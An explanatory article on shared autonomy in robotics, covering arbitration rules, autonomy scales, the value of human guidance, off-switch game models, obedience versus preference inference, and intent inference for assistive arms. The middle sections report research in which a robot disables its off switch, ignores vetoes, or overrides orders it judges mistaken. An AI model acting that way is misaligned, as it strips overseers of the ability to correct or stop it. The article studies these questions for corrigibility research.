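# Shared autonomy in human-robot systems: how a robot's independence changes what human guidance is worth

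## What shared autonomy is, and what human guidance can be worth

In shared autonomy, a person's input and an AI agent's decisions together determine a robot's behaviour. The AI agent is the software that chooses the robot's actions from sensor data. Its rule for choosing them is its policy, which engineers may write by hand or train from data. Shared autonomy systems exist for wheelchair-mounted arms, surgical robots, drones and cars, and they vary widely in how much control they leave to the person.

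Suppose a person wants to use a robot arm on their wheelchair to pick up a cup from a table. With a joystick alone, the person controls every movement. The arm's hand can move in three directions and turn about three axes, but a simple joystick has only two axes. The person therefore moves the hand forward, presses a button to change what the stick controls, lowers the hand, presses the button again, turns the wrist, and continues switching until the fingers close round the cup. A robot working alone needs at most a signal to start. Its cameras locate a cup, its software plans a path, and the arm brings the cup back, though it may not be the one the person wanted. Under shared autonomy, the person might choose a cup by pushing the stick roughly towards it, while the software lines up the wrist and slows the hand before contact.

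### Supervising, taking turns and acting together

A person and a robot can divide control in several ways. In supervisory control, the person sets a goal ("bring the red cup") and the robot works out the movements. In traded control, the two take turns. For example, the person drives the robot's hand close to the cup, then the robot grasps it. In shared control, in the narrow sense, both act on the same movement at the same time.

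Supervisory control began as a way to deal with delay. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 survey of the field by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces it to Ferrell and Sheridan, who proposed it in 1967 for settings where direct control was infeasible. An operator steering a distant robot arm with a six-second delay has to make a small move, wait to see the result, and move again. Twenty such moves add up to two minutes of waiting. Sending a goal once and leaving the small moves to a computer beside the arm removes most of that waiting. The name "shared control" came in the early 1970s from work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the intended task and adjusted the motion to fit it. By then "supervisory control" loosely covered many kinds of remote operation, and writers of the time treated shared and traded control as subtypes of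 it.

Real systems mixed the types from early on. At the end of the 1970s Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, described a manipulator called SUPERMAN, which left the unpredictable parts of a task to the operator and the well-defined subtasks to the machine. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the hand to the nut and recorded a short program to grip it, turn it halfway round and pull. If the pull met resistance, meaning the nut was still on the thread, the program repeated the turn. The operator could take back control of the arm at any time by pulling on the control stick.

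The phrase "shared autonomy" reached robotics nearly twenty years after "shared control". One of the first projects to use it was ROTEX, a German experiment that flew on the space shuttle Columbia in 1993. ROTEX was a small six-axis arm in a laboratory rack, with force, touch, distance and vision sensors in its gripper. The communication delay between the arm and its controllers on Earth was five to seven seconds, according to *ROTEX (1988–1993)*, a page by DLR, the German aerospace centre that ran the project. Ground staff could rehearse a task in a simulated copy of the workspace, including its sensor readings, and the arm then carried out the task in orbit using its real sensors. Hirzinger (1993), in *ROTEX*, used "shared autonomy" for this local sensory feedback. People on the ground decided what the arm should do, and a fast loop on board made the fine adjustments that they could not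 have made in time.

The arm assembled a small truss, opened and closed a bayonet connector, and caught a free-floating object. The catch could be described as autonomy or as teamwork, depending on which part of the control loop the writer considers. DLR calls it autonomous, although the loop ran through the ground station. Fagerer (1994) credits a joint team of scientists and computers on the ground, with software that predicted the object's motion to make up for the delay.

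Researchers have since tried to separate "shared control" from "shared autonomy" but haven't agreed on how. Many roboticists say "shared control" when the person intervenes at the level of individual movements. In 2021, Selvaggio, who also co-wrote the 2026 survey, proposed with other colleagues that in shared control the human adjusts the robot's level of autonomy by hand, while in shared autonomy the system adjusts it. In 2023, Li and colleagues divided the approaches into semi-autonomous control and two kinds of shared control. Hagenow and colleagues treat shared control and shared autonomy as one because the ideas behind them are similar and the systems overlap in practice. This has precedent, since the ROTEX group used the terms interchangeably in 1994. But the merged term covers systems in which the human's job is quite different, so readers can't tell from the name alone what the person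 does.

### Combining two commands

What the person does depends largely on arbitration, the rule that combines the person's command with the robot's or chooses between them. The simplest such rule is a weighted average, known as linear blending:

executed command = α × robot command + (1 − α) × human command

The weight α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot ignores the person. α makes little difference when the person's and the robot's commands point the same way, but when they conflict, the weighted average can be worse than either command.

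Suppose a jug stands 30 cm ahead of the hand, directly between it and the cup. To miss the jug, the hand must be at least 9 cm off to one side when it gets there. The person and the software both command 10 cm per second forward, so the hand arrives in three seconds. The person also steers left at 6 cm per second, and the software steers right at 6 cm per second. Either command alone would carry the hand 18 cm sideways and clear the jug. With α = 0.5, the sideways parts cancel and the hand hits the jug. With α = 0.7, the hand drifts right at 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 6 = 2.4 cm per second, or 7.2 cm in three seconds, and still hits it. The hand gets past only if α is at least 0.75 or at most 0.25. A real person would see the collision coming and push harder or let go, which would change the result, but they would then be putting effort into dealing with the software and less into reaching the cup.

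Designers can get around this in several ways. Some systems raise α only as the software becomes more confident about which object the person wants. Hagenow and colleagues describe one system with a different weight for each direction of movement, and another that shifts authority back to the human as the robot's vision degrades. Traded control avoids averaging because α switches between 0 and 1. Supervisory control does not fit the formula. A goal such as "the red cup" changes the robot's own command, but it can't be averaged with that command because it isn't a velocity.

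### Scales of autonomy, and what they leave out

An autonomy level is how much of a task's sensing, deciding and acting a robot does without human input. The best-known scale, which has ten levels, comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At the lowest level, the human does everything up to the point of handing the job to the computer for execution. At successive levels in the middle, the computer suggests one action, carries it out if the human approves, or carries it out unless the human objects in time. At the highest level, the computer chooses its own actions and decides whether to inform the human. The middle levels are the most useful for thinking about guidance because the computer may be equally skilled at each of them, but if the human doesn't respond, it carries out its suggestion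 only at the level where it doesn't need approval.

In 2014, Beer, Fisk and Rogers proposed a scale for robots, also with ten levels, from manual operation to full autonomy. Each level is defined by whether the person, the robot or both do the sensing, planning and acting. In assisted teleoperation, for example, a person might drive a robot that swerves by itself to avoid a wall. The person does the planning, and the two share the sensing and acting.

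The standard scale for cars is J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE, the vehicle engineers' standards body, first issued it in 2014 and last revised it with the International Organization for Standardization. Level 0 means no driving automation. At Level 1 the car assists with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the driver watches the road throughout. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is engaged. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe state without help, but it works only under set conditions, such as in a mapped city. Level 5 has no such limits. The 2021 revision also added two terms for what people outside the vehicle do. Remote assistance is giving information or advice to a driverless vehicle that keeps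 driving itself, and remote driving is directly controlling its steering, braking and acceleration from elsewhere. The interviewee in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) ranks the addition of these terms among the revision's more important changes.

A common objection to all such scales is that a single number doesn't show which function the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made this point in 2000, when they split automation into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each with its own level. For example, one robot may find every cup in the room but need the person to pick one, while another may be unable to detect cups but follow a hand-drawn path very accurately. A single scale could put both near the middle, even though they need different guidance from the person. A machine's level can also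 change. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) assigns the level to whichever feature is engaged, so the same truck can move between levels during one trip.

A further omission is competence. A high level describes how far people leave the robot alone, and they can leave an unreliable robot alone too. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, give a way to measure the gap. They take all the courses of events that a robot's program can produce within a time limit, from every starting state, and call this set its behaviour potential. The part of the set that passes through a goal state is its success potential. Then

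fulfilment = size of success potential ÷ size of behaviour potential

A fulfilment of 1 means that the robot always succeeds without help. A thermostat that only has to keep a room at or below some temperature scores 1, even though it can do very little. A score of 1 therefore shows that a machine needs no help with its task, but it doesn't measure how hard the task is.

They also simulated a robot that had to cross a 17 by 17 grid with walls, from one corner to the opposite one. In one version the robot moved in the intended direction only 40 per cent of the time. Its policy, computed to collect as much reward as possible, kept it near the start, because it was likely to hit a wall in the narrow passages and the reward at the far corner was too weak to justify the risk. In another version the robot moved as intended 90 per cent of the time, and fulfilment was high. No human intervened in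 either case, so an autonomy scale would give both robots the same level. This was not a controlled comparison, since the second robot also had more time and a policy that gave more weight to distant rewards, but it illustrates that a robot can get no input and still need it. The distinction also applies to current robots. Hagenow and colleagues judge that robot policies built on generative AI, the technique behind chatbots and image generators, remain brittle and generalise poorly to open-ended settings, despite their gains in skill.

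### What guidance is worth

Guidance is any human input meant to change what the robot does. It takes several forms, and each requires something different from the robot.

| Form of guidance | With the cup | What the robot needs in order to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Motion command | Push the stick left | A rule for combining the push with its own movement |
| Goal | "Bring the red cup" | A policy that can find and reach that cup |
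| Correction | Push the moving arm away from a laptop | A way to change the present path, and perhaps later ones |
| Demonstration | Lead the arm through the whole task once | A method for learning a policy from recordings |
| Answer | "The left one", after the robot asks | A measure of its own uncertainty, to know when to ask |
| Permission | Press "yes" before the arm lifts a full cup | A pause before it acts |
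| Veto | Press "stop" | A safe way to stop partway through |

The value of guidance is the expected result with it minus the expected result without it, less the time and effort of giving it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person needs 60 seconds to put right a wrong cup. The robot picks the right cup 70 per cent of the time alone, and 95 per cent of the time if it first asks a question that takes 5 seconds to answer. The answer saves 0.25 × 60 = 15 seconds on average and takes 5, so it is worth 10 seconds. If the robot improves until it is right 90 per cent of the time alone, the same answer saves only 0.05 × 60 = 3 seconds and still takes 5. It is then worth minus 2 seconds, although the person knows just as much as before.

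Guidance can stay valuable as robots improve. If one of the cups holds someone else's medicine and a mistake causes 600 seconds of trouble, the answer to the better robot saves 30 seconds and is worth 25. As the robot becomes more reliable, guidance is useful less often, and its value each time depends more on the stakes. Its value also depends on what the robot does without guidance. The same answer looks more valuable if the robot would otherwise freeze until someone answered than if it would fall back on a decent guess, so anyone who measures the value of guidance has to say which robot was the baseline.

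The value of human guidance depends partly on what information the person has that the robot lacks. This may be a preference that no camera could reveal, such as which cup the person wants, or a fact about the scene that the sensors missed. If the robot already has the information, even a perfect instruction adds nothing.

The value of a person's guidance depends partly on the form in which they can give it. A joystick is good for small corrections, such as "a little to the left", but useless for picking out an object, such as "the one without the chip", while a sentence has the opposite strengths.

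Guiding a robot takes time, physical effort and attention. Time is the easiest of the three to measure. The physical effort can be considerable for a user with limited movement, and the person has to take attention away from something else.

Human guidance can be wrong or absent. A robot that gives the person's commands a large weight will carry out mistaken ones too. Absence is a risk when the design relies on a person who seldom has to act. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", and people in that position lose track of the situation.

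### How much evidence there is

There is a lot of research on these questions, but it is often thin. Hagenow and colleagues searched two large robotics outlets and the journal *Science Robotics* for work from 2020 to 2024, found 405 papers and kept the 195 that developed or tested shared control. Joysticks, keyboards and similar direct controls appear in 54 of them, devices that push back on the user's hand in 44, and physical guidance of the robot in 30. Language appears in only 4, three of them from 2024. A paper can use several methods, so the counts overlap, but researchers clearly know far more about steering a robot than about guiding it with explanations. In 111 of the papers, the main benefit offered was compensating for imperfect human input. Only 10 aimed to let one person accomplish more by spreading their input over several robots.

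Many papers barely test the human side. According to the survey's text, 41 of the 195 had fewer than two participants, which usually meant no user study or an informal demonstration by the researchers. A chart in the survey puts 63 papers in its lowest group, so the true number may be higher. Among the rest, the median study had 10 participants. If 8 out of 10 people succeed with a new system, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. Ten people provide more information when each tries every control method, and ten is a respectable number when the participants are surgeons and surgeons are the intended users.

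The measures vary too. The most common is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task felt. It measures some of the burden that guidance places on a person, but not how much the guidance helps. Success rates and completion times measure that help, but each research group tends to choose its own tasks, and the survey found few shared benchmarks for comparing gains across systems. Most of the experiments also lasted less than an hour, too short to show whether people get better at guiding a robot over weeks of use or start choosing tasks the robot is good at.

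## When a robot should follow an order: the off-switch game and a model of obedience

In the cup example, a person's answer became less valuable as the robot got better at guessing. A veto loses value in the same way, but it also raises the question of whether the robot should obey, since a robot that can act alone may be able to carry on after someone says "stop". A few small mathematical models show when the robot would do better to obey and what has to be true for a person's veto to help, though they leave out nearly everything about real robots.

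### The off-switch game

The best-known of these models is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016), in which a robot is considering a single action. The robot aims to do what is best for a person, but it doesn't know exactly how much the action is worth to them. This worth, U, can be positive or negative. The robot can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing the person, including disabling the switch.

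Suppose the person knows U and never errs. They allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Averaged over everything the robot thinks U might be, that comes to E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expected value. Without the person, the robot has to choose before it knows U. The best it can do is act if U is positive on average and switch off otherwise, which yields max(E[U], 0). The veto is therefore worth

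value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the value of guidance as defined earlier, with no penalty for asking, and it is never negative. If G is the expected gain from the cases where the action is good and L is the expected loss from the cases where it is bad, then E[U] = G − L. A robot that waits gets G, because the person blocks every bad action. A robot that doesn't wait acts when G is larger than L, which gives it G − L, and otherwise switches itself off, which gives it nothing. Waiting therefore adds L in the first case and G in the second, so its value is the smaller of the two. The person adds less as the robot becomes more certain, because L shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes sure the action is good, and G does as it becomes sure the action is bad.

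Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example of Russell's with numbers. A software assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to 60. Booking without asking yields 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice accepts 60 per cent of the time, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so asking yields 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the assistant is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel, and asking is only slightly better than booking outright, yielding 40.5 rather than 40.

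The person's decision has value here only because U affects it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast it with lightning, which might also switch off a waiting robot but would stop good actions as readily as bad ones, so the robot would gain nothing by waiting for it.

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait, but past a certain point made it less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. Their result also depends on the switch being the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn the same thing another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

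### When the person makes mistakes

People make mistakes, and at least one driverless vehicle has followed a person's wrong answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task and the toddler has little idea when it should stop, so putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would make the trip more dangerous.

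In a simple example, an action is worth +10 with probability p > 0.5 and −10 otherwise. The person misjudges it with probability ε, whether it is good or bad.

If the robot waits, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − ε, which contributes 10p(1 − ε). A bad action gets past the person with probability ε, which contributes −10(1 − p)ε. The two add up to 10(p − ε). If the robot acts without asking, it earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1). Subtracting one from the other gives

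value of the veto = 10(1 − p − ε)

A robot that always acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the person's veto helps only if the robot errs more often than the person, whose error rate is ε. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.02, the veto is worth 0.8 points per decision. If the robot improves to p = 0.99 and the person's error rate stays the same, the veto is worth −0.1. About two in three vetoes are then mistakes, because the robot proposes far more good actions than bad ones.

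Comparing error rates is enough only when good and bad actions have equal stakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out a general version in which the stakes can differ and the person can be better at judging one kind of action than the other. Their result amounts to this:

value of the veto = expected harm that the person prevents − expected benefit that the person blocks

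Whether the assistant should ask Alice can depend heavily on the stakes. In the second hotel example, a good booking is worth 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5. Neth calculates that asking is worse than booking without asking once more than about 1.2 per cent of Alice's answers are misleading, even though the assistant itself is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

The fixed error rate is also a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the person as "noisily rational", meaning that they err less when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who errs 2 per cent of the time when 10 points are at stake would err 12.5 per cent of the time over 5 points and about 0.04 per cent of the time over 20. This seems optimistic for robots, because a person may have only a second or two to respond to a robot's most serious mistakes.

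Neth also distinguishes obeying an answer from learning from it. A robot that obeys does whatever the person decides. A robot that only listens takes the answer into account but makes its own choice. On average, listening can't leave the robot worse off if its probabilities are right and listening has no downside of its own. But such a robot will sometimes go ahead after hearing "no", and with p = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, it would ignore every veto.

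### Reviewing selected decisions

A veto that loses points on average can still be worth having in the right cases. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are bad, and the person errs 2 per cent of the time. If the person reviews all 1,000, they will on average stop 9.8 of the bad actions, which saves 98 points. They will also stop 19.8 of the 990 good ones, which loses 198 points, so reviewing everything leaves a net loss of 100.

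Now suppose the robot flags 25 decisions for review, including all 10 bad ones. The person again saves 98 points, but only 15 good actions are exposed to their mistakes, for an expected loss of 3 points. Reviewing the flagged decisions therefore gains 95 points. The person is no better at judging than before. The result changes because 40 per cent of the actions they see are bad, compared with 1 per cent of the whole set.

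The example assumes that the flags miss nothing, that the person is equally likely to err in every case, that good and bad actions have equal stakes, and that asking the person has no drawback. Each row of this table after the first changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change to the example | Points gained by reviewing all 1,000 | Points gained by reviewing the 25 flagged |
|---|---|---|
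| None | −100 | 95 |
| The flags include only 5 of the 10 bad actions | −100 | 45 |
| The person errs on 30 per cent of flagged cases | −170 | 25 |
| Each bad action costs 100 points | 782 | 977 |
| Each question costs 1 point | −1,100 | 70 |

Poor flags still help, because catching even a few bad actions among the 25 outweighs the person's mistakes. But bad actions that aren't flagged go ahead without review.

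The robot's and the person's errors may not be independent, because the same cases may be hard for both. A glass cup on a glass table may confuse the robot's vision software and also be hard to see on an operator's screen. If the person errs on 40 per cent of the flagged cases, the gain disappears. The person's error rate may also depend on how much they have to review. Someone who sees one bad proposal in every hundred could easily start approving every proposal out of habit.

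Higher stakes can make full review the better choice. Reviewing everything breaks even once a bad action loses a little over twice as many points as a good one gains. If each bad action loses 100 points and only half of them are flagged, selected review gains 486 points and full review gains 782. Full review is then worth the extra mistakes, if someone has time to do it. If each question also deducted one point, full review would again be the worse choice, because 1,000 questions would lose more points than the review saves.

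*The Oversight Game* (2025) treats deciding how to use limited human attention as a separate problem from working out what people want. In practice, the robot often has to flag when it needs help, using a fixed threshold or a learned rule, but it won't flag a mistake when it is confidently wrong.

There can be a reason to act without asking even when the person makes no mistakes of judgement, because the robot may know something that they don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, use the example of a program that offers to delete some files. The user knows whether their computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system. The program knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

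| User's system | Payoff of running old code | Payoff of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | 5 |

If the program always waits, the user can't tell which code they are approving. Their best rule is to refuse on the old system, where running the code loses 1 point on average, and accept on the new one. This earns (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1 point on average. If the program instead runs old code at once and waits only with new code, the user keeps the same rule and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

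The program could fix this by telling the user which code it has. If it can pass on everything it has observed, the user can safely make every decision. Partial remedies are less predictable. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or giving the machine less, can make it optimal for the machine to wait less often. Their model still assumes that asking the person has no downside and that there is only one decision to make.

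### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

Most guidance comes as a series of orders, and a robot can learn from each one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who orders an action in every round and a robot that either carries it out or chooses another. The person knows what they care about but sometimes doesn't order the best action. The robot has a list of features that might matter, such as speed or distance from fragile objects, and estimates from past orders how much weight the person gives to each.

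Suppose someone has directed a robot arm around their laptop fifty times and then orders it to carry a full cup straight over the keyboard. A literally obedient robot follows the order, but one that acts on the person's inferred preferences may treat it as a mistake and go around the laptop.

Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the "autonomy advantage" as the average extra reward it earns compared with literal obedience. They prove that a robot that has a correct model and acts on its best estimate of the person's preferences never does worse on average than an obedient one. If the person sometimes errs, the robot does better, but only by sometimes disobeying.

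In the simulations, the robot chose among ten actions, each described by ten features. It was very obedient at first, when it had little information besides the orders. As its estimates of what the person wanted improved, it disobeyed more often, until it followed an order only when the order was the best choice available. When the simulated person was less reliable, this took longer because the robot learned less from each order, but its eventual advantage over an obedient robot was larger because there were more mistakes to avoid. No real people took part, and the simulated person's mistakes followed a known formula.

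How the robot estimates preferences also affects its early behavior. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the weights that make the person's past orders most probable, without assuming in advance what people usually want. With suitable limits on the weights, a robot using this method obeys the first order if some set of preferences would make that order the best choice. A robot that begins with assumptions about the person may override even a first order. The maximum-likelihood robot also behaves the same even if its engineers misjudge how error-prone the person is, as long as the person's mistakes follow the assumed pattern.

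### When the robot's model is wrong

All these advantages of disobedience depend on the robot having a good model of the person. When Milli and colleagues left features that the person cares about out of the model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been, and in some cases it did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. For example, the person may never want the arm to use a guest's cup, but the robot's model doesn't include who owns each cup. If the person orders a cup that is further away because the nearer one belongs to a guest, the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings the guest's cup.

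Extra features did much less harm. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary but still ended up with the full advantage over literal obedience. If engineers are unsure whether a feature matters to people, including it is therefore safer.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether its model can explain each order taken alone. If too many orders fail this check, the robot assumes its model is incomplete and continues to obey. In the simulation, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

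Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a robot can be wrong in ways that its own uncertainty doesn't cover. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to serve a person whose preferences it has to learn. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 point. A risky action is worth 2 points in half of cases and −50 in the other half, and only the person knows which case it is. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54.

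A robot with this error still doesn't know which case it is in, but it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so no order can change its choice. The error loses 50 points in 5 per cent of games, or 2.5 points per game on average. The robot can't earn more than 2 points in any of the other games, so the person would be better off without it. An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should carry on.

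Carey then considers a robot whose response to the switch is hard-coded, so its calculations can't override it. The person orders the safe action and presses the switch if the robot starts on the risky one. This yields 1 point when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9. But if there is a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty robot takes it and the improvement is lost. Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates a new problem, since a large enough reward makes a working robot shut down too.

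The trial period doesn't catch every fault either. Suppose the robot's software treats two different actions as the same one, and performs the worse of the two whenever it chooses that action. Its predictions of the person's orders look perfect during the trial, but afterwards it does the wrong thing every time. Carey therefore argues for a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check separately from the rest of the software.

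Gleave, who wrote *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* with Freedman, replies that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. As far as Gleave knows, the creators of CIRL never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. This answers the charge that their theorem is mistaken, since the theorem assumes a correct model, but not Carey's practical concern that people need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong. The two positions may still be compatible, because Carey thinks a separately verified shutdown module could work within the CIRL framework.

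Gleave also replies that strict deference may not be desirable. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate would be safe but practically useless. A robot that asks only when it is unsure would be much more helpful, provided that it is unsure at the right times. That condition brings back Carey's problem. If a robot is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, a request for chocolate may not change its mind, because it can explain the request as a mistake. The off-switch game was attractive partly because engineers wouldn't have to specify human preferences exactly. Neth argues that once people's answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on what it initially assumed about their preferences, and those assumptions may be just as hard to get right.

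Some researchers have looked for ways to make a machine obedient that don't depend on its uncertainty about human preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks safety goals, including keeping the off switch working, above the task reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) argues that the off-switch result applies only to a machine already trying to serve a person's interests, and proposes a way to alter any goal so that the machine accepts correction.

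Even a robot with a correct model may fail to switch off if it has more than one decision to make. Freedman and Gleave imagine a game of 100 rounds in which the person responds to the robot's first proposal by telling it to shut down. The robot learns that the proposal was bad, but it has 99 rounds left and other actions to suggest, so it earns the most by staying on and trying another. They suggest giving the person another response, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game, so that the person can reserve "shut down" for when they want the robot to switch off.

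Shutting down a physical robot can also do harm. The off-switch game assigns shutdown a value of zero, which is reasonable for an arm resting on a table. But an arm holding a full cup over a laptop may need to put the cup down before shutting down, and a car in fast traffic may need to reach the side of the road first.

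## An assistive arm that guesses which object the user wants

In the models so far, a robot had to work out what an action was worth to a person. An assistive arm usually just has to work out which of the objects in front of it the user wants. Its only clue may be how the user moves a joystick.

Many people with motor impairments can work only a few controls at a time, so they have to keep switching which of the arm's movements a simple joystick controls, as with the wheelchair-mounted arm described earlier. The Kinova MICO, a commercial assistive arm, has three of these control modes for a two-axis joystick. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) cites interviews in which owners of such arms said they generally didn't try to eat with them because it took too much effort, although eating is one of the tasks where an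 arm would matter most.

In intent inference, the robot estimates the user's goal from the joystick movements the user already makes, so the user doesn't have to state it. Some goals are hard to put into words, such as the exact spot to put a cup down or the size of a bite to cut. Earlier studies also suggested that having to state every goal makes working with a robot less effective.

### From a push of the stick to a probability

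To infer which object the user wants, the arm needs a prior (the probability of each goal before the user does anything) and a model of how a user with each goal would move the stick. It combines the two using Bayes' rule.

Suppose a red cup stands 40 cm ahead of the robot's hand and 30 cm to the left, and a blue cup stands 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right. Each is 50 cm away. The robot has no reason to favour either, so the prior is 50 per cent for each. For the user model, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, give every push a cost that depends on the goal:

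cost of a push = distance to the goal afterwards − distance before + length of the push

A push towards the goal has a low cost and a push away from it has a high one. The model assumes that the probability of a push is proportional to exp(−β × cost), so users mostly make low-cost pushes but sometimes make high-cost ones. A higher β means users are more consistent, and at β = 0 their pushes are random and carry no information.

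Now the user pushes the stick and the hand moves 5 cm to the left. With β = 0.2 per centimetre, the update is:

| Cup | Prior | Distance after the push | Cost of the push | exp(−0.2 × cost) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50% | 47.2 cm | 2.2 | 0.65 | 77% |
| Blue | 50% | 53.2 cm | 8.2 | 0.20 | 23% |

The last column is each cup's prior times its weight, rescaled so that the two values add up to 100 per cent. A second push of 5 cm to the left brings the red cup's probability to 91 per cent.

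The result depends on the assumptions. With β = 0.05, which assumes much clumsier steering, the first push would raise the red cup's probability only to 57 per cent. If the user had chosen the blue cup on four out of five earlier occasions, and the prior reflected this, the red cup's probability after the first push would be 45 per cent, still slightly below the blue cup's. If the user had pushed straight ahead, the hand would have come equally close to both cups and the probabilities wouldn't have changed.

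Javdani and colleagues use the same kind of inference with a different cost function. The cost per moment is constant far from any object and shrinks with the remaining distance close to one. They chose this because users move fast and steadily at first, then slow down to line up the hand. Under this model, staying near an object is evidence that the user wants it. Their robot also counts only the user's pushes as evidence, not its own movements. If it counted both, it would move towards the most likely object, treat the shorter distance as a sign that the user wanted that object, and raise its estimate without any new evidence from the user.

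### Helping before the goal is certain

The robot can act on these probabilities through policy blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa set out in 2013. The software picks the most likely goal, computes a command for reaching it, and takes a weighted average of that command and the user's. The robot's command gets more weight as the robot becomes more confident. Many older schemes are special cases of this method with particular weights, including those in which the robot takes over completely once it is confident enough.

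The version that Javdani and colleagues tested measures confidence by closeness:

confidence = 1 − d ÷ D, or 0 if d is larger than D

Here d is the distance from the hand to the nearest position where it could grasp something, and D is a cut-off. If D is 25 cm, the robot gives no help when the hand is 50 cm from both cups, even after the second push makes the red cup 91 per cent likely. At 10 cm from a cup, the confidence is 0.6. The user therefore does most of the reaching alone.

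Javdani and colleagues propose an alternative based on the observation that some movements are useful whichever object the user wants. They treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for choosing actions step by step when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can observe x, the position of its hand and the objects, but not g, the user's goal. At each step the user gives an input u, the robot observes it and chooses an action a, and u and a together move the hand. Every step has a cost until the hand reaches the goal. The robot updates its probability for each goal after each input and tries to minimize the total expected cost.

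An exact solution would have to plan for every sequence of future pushes and for what the robot would learn from each, which isn't feasible when the hand can move continuously. Hindsight optimization simplifies the problem. For each goal, the robot computes Q(x, u, a), the cost of taking action a now and then acting as well as possible with that goal known. It then chooses the action with the lowest average:

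expected cost of a = sum over goals of P(goal) × Q for that goal

In effect, the robot plans as if it will learn the goal after its next step. This makes it underestimate how difficult the rest of the task will be, since a robot that knows the goal never has to compromise. The robot also never acts just to gather information. For example, it won't move the hand to a place where the user's next push would clearly show which of the two cups they want. Javdani and colleagues accept this because the user keeps supplying information anyway, and because earlier work suggested that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers. With a simple cost function, the robot can recompute its action 50 times a second.

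When the two cups are equally likely, moving 5 cm forward brings the hand 3.9 cm closer to both, while moving 5 cm left brings it closer to one and takes it further from the other. The robot therefore moves straight ahead without waiting for evidence of which cup the user wants. Once the probability of the red cup reaches 77 per cent, the robot moves about 4 cm left for every 10 cm forward. But if the hand is directly between two equally likely cups, moving toward one takes it equally far from the other, so the robot stays still until the user pushes one way.

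### Grasping and eating

Javdani and colleagues compared the two methods in a grasping task with 10 people, who all had experience in robotics. Each person picked up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. They had two joysticks, one for the horizontal plane and one for height, so steering was fairly easy even without help. They finished significantly faster and moved the joysticks less with hindsight optimization.

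The ten participants did not like hindsight optimization more than blending. Asked on a seven-point scale whether they would like to use each system, they gave blending an average of 4.9 and hindsight optimization 4.1. When they compared the two directly, on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimization, the average was 2.9. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few people that is only weak evidence of no preference. They did report feeling significantly less in control with hindsight optimization. One participant had become faster with it but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

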